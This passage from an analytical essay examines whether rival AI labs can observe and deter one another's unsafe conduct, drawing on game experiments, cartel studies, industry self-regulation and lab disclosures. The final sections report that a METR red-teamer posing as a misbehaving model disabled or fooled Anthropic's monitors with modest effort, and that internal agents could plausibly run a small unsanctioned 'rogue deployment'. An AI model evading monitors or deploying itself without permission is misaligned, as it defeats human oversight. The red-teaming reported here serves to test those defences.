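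This temptation may explain why the main hypothesis failed. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance the prediction that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. After the first round, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The researchers later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but found no such relationship.

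The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. The clearest was that people tended to follow a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own. In the simplest regression, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. The result is weaker in the type of regression they had registered in advance, where it narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

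The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In the full regression, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when each player's first move is left out (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler regression that averages over what both players had just done, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

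The rules also imposed no penalty on a trailing player who chose Unsafe and still lost, whereas a lab that caused a serious disaster while trying to catch up could harm everyone, including itself. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how readily a trailing lab would take such a risk.

### When visible misconduct spreads

The response to unsafe moves in this experiment looks like the retaliation that deters defection in repeated-game theory, but it deterred little, since more than half of all choices were Unsafe. Players' ability to see a rival's Unsafe choice may have led to more unsafe conduct.

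People may have copied an Unsafe move to punish it, to recover lost ground, or to avoid being the only one still playing Safe. The same move served all three purposes in this game, so the choices alone cannot show which mattered. The motive matters for labs because a lab that cuts its own safety work only to punish a rival could use other penalties instead, while one that does so to catch up will still want to cut it when other penalties are available.

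The experiment cannot show whether visibility did more harm than good, because every participant could see the rival's previous move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that the regressions show only associations. The two players in a pair had been influencing each other since the first round, so an Unsafe reply in round six may have depended as much on round two as on round five. A direct test of visibility would run the same race with rivals' moves visible to some pairs and hidden from others. It could also separate the effects of seeing conduct and seeing capability by showing some players only whether their rival had been Safe and others only how far the rival had progressed.

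People also did not behave as an evolutionary version of this game predicts. When players strongly favour copying the highest-earning strategy, that version predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People actually played Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time, with no sharp drop at the highest risk. Fernández Domingos and Han could match these rates more closely only by assuming that people weakly favour copying successful strategies and often try others at random.

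### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play this race. They compared 60 records of play from each language model with records from 340 people. They also fitted a statistical model that predicted each player's next choice from five facts, including the rival's last move. The last column of the table shows how much of the statistical model's predictions came from that move.

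| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe most often, 73% to 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of its next choice. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in how strongly its choices followed its rival's, although it chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did.

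The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. The model almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Because it was playing against a copy of itself, its rival did the same, so the rival's last move mostly reflected the risk level.

People also varied much more than any one model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, they found people in all eleven, while the records from Claude Opus 5 all fell into two. A hundred runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a hundred people, and an even worse one for a handful of companies that differ in their owners, finances and beliefs about risk.

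Small changes in the instructions greatly changed how the models played. The researchers told some models how the executive running their company felt about risk, using six descriptions that ranged from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, attitudes to risk, as measured by the researchers, had almost no connection with Unsafe play. Designers of a simulation of rival labs could therefore get nearly any result they wanted by changing how they described the executives.

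A model may also choose a move without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Larger models may well do better, but the result is still a reason to test whether a model follows the game before treating its moves as a strategy.

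Adding rivals had no consistent effect in races of three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in races of three, 27% in races of four and 22% in races of five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. These results do not fit the simple prediction that more competitors mean less safety, but the experiment covered only two models, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

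### Repeated dealings against a record

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared repeated play with a record of players' past conduct. Six language models, one of them a version of another with reasoning switched off, played four games in which each player gains by not cooperating, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a common fund. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

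They then ran versions of the games in which the same players met repeatedly, and others in which each player met new partners every round but saw a record of each partner's past conduct. In the repeated versions, there was an 80% chance of another round after each one, and players saw up to three past rounds. A score of 0 in the table means the models did as well as if everyone had defected, and a score of 1 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

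| Arrangement | What the models could see or do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | Nothing about the past | 0.07 |
| Repetition | See what the same partners did in earlier rounds | 0.59 |
| Simple record | See a new partner's earlier rounds with others | 0.32 |
| Fuller record | Also see the history of the partner's former partners | 0.23 |
| Mediator | Let a third party choose, by rules known in advance | 0.70 |
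| Contract | Agree on payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 |

All of these arrangements except the single game can in theory support full cooperation, but a record raised cooperation much less than repeated dealings with the same partners did. The difference between the two kinds of record is smaller than the margin of error on either, so it is only weak evidence that a fuller record is worse.

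The models' choices suggest why the records worked badly. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Models therefore had little reason to build a good record, since it brought no better treatment than a blank one. In their written reasoning, models were also unsure of a partner's intentions much more often than under the other arrangements.

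*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, by Tewolde and colleagues, suggests that the models had no way to agree on what a history meant. One model might read a defection as misconduct and another as fair punishment. Recording the context of each act, as theory recommends, helps only if readers know how to interpret it. The paper cites a 2001 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which people, too, seemed to judge others by simple rules about what those others had done. For labs, a body that examined the context and published a plain finding, such as "in breach since May", might work better than a long log that each company had to interpret for itself.

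It is less clear whether people handle reputation better than models. Tewolde and colleagues also cite a 2001 experiment by Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues, which suggested that people give more under indirect than direct reciprocity. But in that experiment, people who had received help passed it on to someone else, rather than responding to a record of that person's behavior.

CoopEval tests repeated interaction and a record of past behavior separately, whereas labs would add a record to their existing relationships. A lab would then see both how a rival had treated it and how that rival had treated others. CoopEval does not test this combination, so its low scores for records do not show how much a record would add, or that labs should avoid keeping one. Tewolde also stresses that the scores apply only to the designs tested, and that a record might do better with an agreed rule for interpreting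 it.

Tewolde and colleagues separately ran a stag hunt, in which records looked more useful. Without help, some models often missed the better of the two outcomes. Both kinds of record solved this problem for the two weakest models, but contracts did not. This fits the earlier argument that assurance is enough in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Selection among the models strengthened cooperation in repeated games. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher scores gradually replaced those with lower ones. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated games but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in single games. They could not run this simulation for the records. The improvement came from replacing weaker players with better ones, which can happen among software agents but would be slow and uncertain among a few large companies.

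Mediators and contracts scored highest, but both assume that someone will carry out what the players agreed. A model that accepted a contract could not refuse to pay. Labs would need a court, a regulator or some other body with power over all of them to get the same guarantee.

### From players to companies

These experiments show the effect of a rule better than they predict how often companies would cooperate. When researchers change only the chance of another round and behaviour changes too, the cause is fairly clear. The rate of cooperation depends much more on who is playing. Among people, it varied widely with practice, and among language models it varied with the model and the wording of the prompt.

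The experiments also involved much smaller stakes and much less time than corporate decisions do. Participants at Harvard earned $22 on average and took 1.3 seconds over a typical decision. Those in the simulated AI race received £2 and could win up to £5 more. The models had nothing to gain or lose. A lab's board may spend months on a decision worth billions of dollars, which should reduce careless mistakes but also increases the reward for a well-planned breach.

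People within a company may also want different things. Its chief executive may want to slow down while investors want a release, and safety staff may threaten to resign if the company breaks a promise. These conflicts can make a lab less predictable to its rivals, but they can also make a breach harder to carry out or hide. Experiments in which each player is one person, or a model following one instruction, leave out such conflicts.

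The experimenters also settled questions that labs would dispute. Players knew the payoffs, and in the AI race they knew exactly how each Unsafe move raised their risk. They did not have to judge whether a rival's shorter test was negligent or just more efficient. Labs disagree about how dangerous their models are, so two labs could see the same conduct and disagree about whether it was unsafe.

Language models are still useful for trying out designs cheaply. Researchers could use them to find out whether a proposed record is confusing or easy to exploit, and then test the better versions on people, ideally managers who know the industry. Such tests should include delay, because a lab might not learn of a rival's secret training run for months. In all the experiments described here, players who could see a rival's move at all saw it before the next round.

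## What other industries show about watching rivals

In most of the experiments, players had little at stake and saw their rivals' moves immediately. Companies in other industries have faced similar choices with large sums at stake and slower, less reliable information. Some of the best evidence comes from cartels. Their members face a temptation to defect similar to the one AI labs face, although a cartel's restraint harms its customers, while restraint among labs could protect the public.

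### Cartels that could see what rivals did

Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete used to post list prices but give customers large, confidential discounts. The Danish competition authority expected buyers to get better deals if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect actual invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish them plant by plant, about once a quarter. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, found that average prices for the two grades of concrete covered rose by 15–20% in less than a year, while annual inflation was 1–2%.

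The authority released the January 1994 prices on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July. Four plants supplied nearly the whole market around Aarhus, and their prices rose by 20–25% between April and July, then levelled off. Early in the period, some prices differed from the average by as much as 30%. By the end, all were within about 2–4% of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

Albaek and colleagues think publication weakened competition. A producer that cut its price secretly could win a rival's customer before the rival noticed, but once invoices were public, rivals could see the cut and respond. The information arrived about three months late, and the authority sampled only the first month of each quarter, so a discount given only in February and March would never have appeared.

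The list prices were already public, and they had not stopped firms from undercutting one another. A lab's published safety policy is rather like a list price, because rivals can learn from it what the lab has announced but not what it does. The source of the information also mattered. Albaek and colleagues doubt that the industry's trade association could have done the same job, because a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to misreport its prices. The authority took the prices from invoices instead.

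The study does not fully isolate the effect of publication because it has no prices from before January 1994 or from regions that the authority left out. Construction was also recovering, but Albaek and colleagues argue that this explains little of the price rise, since concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, plants had plenty of spare capacity, and the price of cement fell. Their explanation also fits the much smaller price rises in Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants were too far apart to compete much. Even so, some firms may simply have learned that they were offering bigger discounts than they needed to, which would have raised prices without any fear of retaliation. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996 after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by going up.

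The Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of US railroads in the 1880s, had faster information but still broke down repeatedly. Its three to five members carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Cartels were legal then, so the committee could openly set an official rate and assign each railroad a share of the traffic. The *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* published weekly statistics on how the cartel was working, according to *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013). But railroads could still offer secret discounts, and a railroad that lost traffic could not be sure whether a rival had undercut it or demand had shifted.

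In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) tested whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain 328 weeks of a railroad cartel's prices and shipments, and found that they could not. The railroads seemed to switch between cooperation and price wars. Porter estimated that they cooperated in 246 of the weeks, or 75%, while press reports from the time suggest 62%. Most of the breakdowns came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and the cartel recovered from each. Green and Porter's theory predicts this pattern of temporary price wars.

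The theory also implies that the railroads fought price wars when nobody had cheated. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) found some support for this. He tested several possible signs of cheating, such as one railroad suddenly carrying an unusually large share of the grain, and found little evidence that they set off the price wars. Unexpected changes in demand seemed to matter more. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar conclusion from grain prices, finding that the cartel tended to break down after traders had misjudged the price in New York. If these studies are right, weekly statistics were not enough to prevent costly price wars when nobody had cheated.

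Other economists blame the breakdowns on cheating or debt. In 1965, Paul MacAvoy argued that the railroads of that period failed to sustain cartels because they could not stop one another from cheating. *The JEC Revisited* points out that a cartel of express delivery companies had no breakdowns in the same years. Those companies were all creditors, while the railroads had large debts that may have made them too impatient to pass up a quick gain. But this compares only two cartels, and other differences between them could explain the result.

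### What ends cartels

Many studies of other cartels suggest that secret cheating rarely ends them. In *What Determines Cartel Success*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed case studies of cartels in 19 industries. New competitors ended just over a third of the cartel episodes, disputes over how to share the gains ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than one in ten. Statistical studies of international cartels report a higher share for cheating, 24% to 59% of breakdowns, but they count cheating and open disagreement together.

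Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels still invested in ways for members to watch one another, so that they would not have to rely on price wars. Members of a citric acid cartel in the 1990s shared monthly sales figures, and a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less. Between the world wars, American sugar refiners had an institute that heard the defence of any member accused of cheating. The other refiners ignored or matched most violations rather than starting a price war.

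Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted eight years on average. Antitrust action ended almost 80% of them, and only six ended mainly because of cheating. The table shows how common various practices were and whether cartels that used them were more or less likely to collapse from within. Collapse from within includes cases where a member reported the cartel to the authorities.

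| Practice | Share of cartels | Risk of collapse from within |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging data to monitor one another | 80% | No significant difference |
| Assigning territories or customers to members | 80% | No significant difference |
| Working to keep outsiders out of the market | 36% | Somewhat lower in some analyses |
| Compensating members when sales differ from quotas | 33% | Lower |
| Using a trade association to run the agreement | 31% | Lower |
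| Retaliating against apparent cheating | 19% | Higher |

The result for monitoring is hard to interpret because nearly all the cartels monitored their members, and those that did not may have had less need to. A cartel that gives each member its own territory can sometimes rely on public data. Hoffmann-La Roche, the leading producer of vitamin B2, could check on its Japanese partner by reading Japan's export statistics, because no other cartel member produced the vitamin there.

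Retaliation and collapse may also cause each other. Levenstein and Suslow note that cartels often retaliated when members disagreed about the terms, so the same dispute may have caused both the retaliation and the collapse. The sample includes only cartels that authorities caught, so it probably leaves out many that fell apart within months. Still, the results are consistent with the theoretical case for mild penalties that allow a return to cooperation.

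Some of these cartels used outsiders to make their information credible without revealing all of it. Makers of insulated pipes had auditors certify their annual sales and then exchanged the certificates. Cartonboard producers sent figures on orders, output and sales to Fides, a Swiss trust company, which returned only the totals. Labs could use a similar intermediary for sensitive information, but an industry total would not show which lab had broken an agreement.

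A cartel's survival also depends on its most impatient member. In the 2010 study, a cartel was more likely to collapse if one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, while general interest rates made no difference. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's later study of more than 500 US cartels, found more break-ups when real interest rates were high. A lab that urgently needed money might likewise break an agreement that richer rivals would keep, even if all of them could see it happen.

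Monitoring within a cartel does not stop outsiders from entering the market. In the vitamin B6 market, Chinese producers' share of world sales rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel soon gave up. High prices attract new producers, and a slowdown by the leading labs would similarly let others win customers by offering a better model. An agreement to slow down would have to include the likely entrants, or at least be short enough that they could not catch up.

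### Inspection and sanctions among nuclear and chemical companies

Some competitors have watched one another to improve safety. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant partly melted down. Later that year, US utilities with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they feared another accident at any plant could threaten the whole industry. The institute's inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, and the institute then grades the plant from 1 to 5.

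The institute shares the grades with the chief executives of its member companies but does not publish them. An executive whose plant is doing badly therefore has to face peers who know this and whose own plants could suffer if that plant has an accident. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could go further. According to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the institute had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. This backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where the institute had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a harsh assessment, and the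 company's top executives soon left.

In his 1994 book on the institute, Joseph Rees concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. But the evidence does not isolate its effect. Every US utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve, since a well-run reactor spends less time shut down.

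The chemical industry tried a similar idea without the sanctions. Its reputation had suffered after several accidents, above all the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

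The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not specify how much pollution to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices.

To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used emissions data that US law required factories to report. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members did not improve faster than non-members.

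Some of the analyses suggest that members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, improvement sped up among non-members but not among members. One possible reason is that activists and regulators turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

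King and Lenox suggest that a shared code of conduct can act as a "smoke screen". If careful and careless companies sign the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and careless companies gain the most by joining. A safety pledge signed by every AI lab could have the same effect if nobody checked who was keeping it.

The industry later added outside checks. In 2002 its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included "third-party verification". Over the next few years, the association also began requiring independent auditors to certify members' management systems. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a federal report that credited the research with helping the programme achieve its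 promise.

Certification made it harder for a company to adopt the codes only on paper. But an auditor who certifies a management system confirms that the company has procedures and follows them, not that it pollutes less. Neither the industry's statement nor King's account measures the effect of certification on emissions. For labs, the equivalent would be an auditor who confirmed that a company had a testing process without judging whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

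### Reports without names and ratings with them

Aviation has a system that helps competitors learn from mistakes without judging one another. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

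Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Pilots, controllers and others report incidents and near misses. NASA removes anything that could identify the people reporting, sends out warnings about urgent hazards and publishes the reports. In return for a prompt report, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for crimes or accidents. The FAA had tried to run the system itself in 1975, but handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them.

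Pilots have sent in a very large number of reports, which suggests they trust the reporting system. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades, and a rise in reports could mean either more incidents or greater willingness to report them.

Leaving names out of reports makes people more willing to file them, but it also prevents the system from supporting reputations. An airline cannot tell which rival has become careless, so it cannot respond. A similar system for AI would help labs avoid repeating one another's accidents, but it would not deter a lab from cutting its safety work. A system meant to do both would probably need two separate channels, because labs would report less if they expected to be penalized for what they reported.

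Online markets do the reverse and attach a public record to each seller. In 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues published an experiment measuring the value of such a record on eBay. An established seller of vintage postcards with an excellent record sold matched lots under that identity and under new ones with little history. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots from the established identity. Because the same person sold similar goods in both cases, the experiment isolates the effect of the record much better than the industry studies can.

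A second part of the experiment compared new identities with and without negative ratings. One or two negative ratings made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. Buyers may already have distrusted newcomers, or they may not have looked closely.

The premium gives established sellers a reason to behave well, while newcomers earn measurably less because they have no history. But eBay buyers rate something that affects them directly, unlike a lab's precautions against dangers to the public. Even a premium of 8% might not outweigh what a lab could gain by releasing a much better model months before its rivals.

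### How far the cases apply to AI labs

The safety schemes differ in four ways that affect how much they can tell us about labs.

| Group | Number of companies | Does one accident hurt the others? | Regulator | Same customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear utilities | A few dozen | Yes, severely | Strong, able to shut a plant | Mostly not |
| US chemical companies | 130–160 members in the study, among about 1,500 companies | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Present, but did not enforce the codes | Often |
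| US airlines | Dozens | Partly | Strong, but kept apart from the reports | Often |
| Frontier AI labs | A handful | Probably, if the accident is serious | Partial, and different in each country | Mostly yes |

The small number of labs is an advantage because each could more easily follow what the others were doing, and a careless lab could not hide among many others, as a small chemical company could. However, in Levenstein and Suslow's study of 81 cartels, those with more members were no more likely to collapse.

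Shared blame is a weaker protection than it seems. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails. This gives companies a reason to act together, but also lets each rely on the others' efforts. King and Lenox argue that the chemical companies were protecting their common reputation more than the environment, so persuading the public could serve them just as well as cutting pollution. A lab might also gain from a rival's accident if customers saw the lab as the safer alternative, which was rarely possible for a nuclear utility.

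The regulator may be the most important difference between the nuclear and chemical cases. The nuclear institute could rely on a commission with the power to close a plant, while the chemical association could do little more than embarrass its members. Antitrust rules also limited the penalties those members could impose on one another. King and Lenox therefore suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". But the two industries differed in many other ways, and comparing just two cases cannot show that sanctions explain the different results.

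The nuclear analogy is limited most by the fact that AI labs compete for the same customers, while most US utilities in the institute's early years sold electricity in their own regions at regulated prices. An engineer from one utility could inspect another's reactor without learning anything that would help take its customers, and a utility that took time to fix a problem did not lose business to one that ignored it. A rival's engineer inside an AI lab could learn about research worth billions of dollars. Labs would therefore need inspectors who did not work for their competitors, and these would be harder to find because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the labs.

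Airlines show that companies can compete for the same customers and still share safety information. But an airline gives up little by sharing an incident report, and none of the safety schemes involved companies holding back the product they were selling. These schemes are better evidence about whether labs could keep a common testing standard or exchange reports of failures than about whether they could keep to a slower pace.

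Cartels are the closer comparison for an agreement to slow down, because their members restricted what they competed on, often for years. But cartel members had a stronger motive to cooperate than labs would. A successful cartel raises its members' profits almost at once, whereas labs that slowed down together could lose revenue, and much of the benefit would go to the public as a lower risk of disaster. Good monitoring might let labs detect a breach as well as a cartel does, but it would not give them a cartel's financial reason to cooperate.

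## What labs can now see of one another

AI labs learn about their rivals mainly from what those rivals release to everyone, and they have nothing as exact as the invoice prices that the Danish authority published. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally hard, so researchers study other labs' papers and safety documents instead. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has seen inside several labs. She finds that the public documents rarely give enough detail for one lab to reproduce another's safety methods.

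### What labs publish about themselves

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing how it tested the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and what safeguards it added. Rivals see the card at release, by which time the lab may have been using the model internally for months. The lab chooses the tests and writes the card. Outside testers contribute to some cards, but nobody outside the lab checks the whole card. Rivals can learn a good deal about the finished model from the card, but very little about how fast the lab trained it or how many people worked on its safety.

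Safety frameworks set out which capabilities would make a lab add safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Rivals can compare versions and see at once when a lab changes its rules. But the lab itself usually decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a framework shows what the lab has announced but not whether the lab follows it.

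Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess its models and safeguards as a whole. In the public version of the August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Both versions may have been accurate, but a rival with only the public one could not tell how close Anthropic's estimate was to 2.

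METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, so rivals learned of the possible crossing sixteen weeks after July 15.

Redaction made a substantial difference to METR's assessment in a second review, which covered the same report's section on misaligned models. The details come from a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The private version of the report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged that two ways a model could sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public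 version suggested. It recommended that Anthropic release four of the withheld facts.

Outside reviewers can also expose a weak argument. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and coarse to be much evidence about the overall risk. METR could conduct this review only because Anthropic invited it to.

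### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now require labs to disclose more, or soon will. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is similar. In the EU, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

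| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What rivals can read | What goes only to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model at release | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
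| EU code of practice | The duties behind it have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | Summaries, where publishing them helps to manage a risk | The full framework, a report on each of the riskiest models before it goes on sale, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

SB 53 requires no independent audit, and a lab may redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies what it removed. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a leading lab. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand information and test models itself, and the Commission can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, although both remain bound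 by the Act.

Under these rules, officials receive the information that rivals would most want about a lab's conduct. A California official may learn that a lab's internal model has caused a serious incident, but the law exempts the lab's report from public-records requests. From 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries that do not identify the companies. Like NASA's aviation reports, these summaries may help labs learn from one another's accidents without revealing which lab has become careless. The laws therefore help governments penalize labs much more than they help rivals retaliate.

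### What labs tell one another directly

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other already sold, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published their results on August 27. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests.

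A rival's tests have a clear advantage over a lab's own because the lab has had no chance to train its models to pass them. Each lab also had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's work. But the exercise covered only finished models, and OpenAI had already released a successor, GPT-5, by the time the results came out. Neither lab learned how the other trained its models, what it was using internally or how fast it was progressing.

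The Frontier Model Forum is a more permanent channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in models and ways to exploit them, threats from people trying to misuse models, and dangerous capabilities. Members can pass on such warnings faster than they could publish them, but outsiders cannot see what they share or whether a member is holding back.

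Warnings of this kind help every member and reveal little about the sender's plans. The agreement does not cover how much each lab spends on safety or whether it has paused a training run. Sharing that information would be harder to arrange, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other about their plans. Cotra notes that people have tried to share safety evidence privately between labs and found it very difficult.

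### Staff, leaks and benchmarks

Researchers often move between labs, and California does not enforce contracts that stop them from joining a competitor. A new hire may know how seriously their last lab took its safety rules, which no system card would reveal. But confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law limit what they may tell others, and what they know soon goes out of date. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to officials or to senior people in their own company, but not those who tell a rival or a journalist.

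Job candidates also carry information between labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have cited it. This could spread practices that applicants can see and care about, but it would do less for precautions inside a secret training run, which no applicant can observe.

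Labs learn some things about one another from leaks and resignations. Leaked material in 2026 indicated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models, larger than its Opus line. Rivals learned about Anthropic's capabilities from this, but not about its safety work. A resignation can show that an insider is alarmed, but when an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI, rivals still had to work out whether the concern was about Anthropic's conduct or the whole industry's.

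Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, give the fastest independent information because outsiders can run them as soon as a lab releases a model. However, they measure only capability, and mostly that of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used public models to study how far AI could speed up AI research, and found that the relevant capabilities were becoming harder to measure. A rival may learn from a high score that a lab has moved fast, but only after the training is over.

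### Assessors inside the labs

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went further than earlier assessments because it covered models that companies had not released. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models. METR assessed each company in February and March instead of waiting for a model release, and thinks such assessments could happen regularly.

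METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. To test the defences, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read much of a model's reasoning.

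The report gave labs a common account of a danger they all faced, but it covered only one point in time and only companies that had agreed to take part. METR also lists Amazon as a past partner in pilot assessments, but does not list Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, or any Chinese lab.

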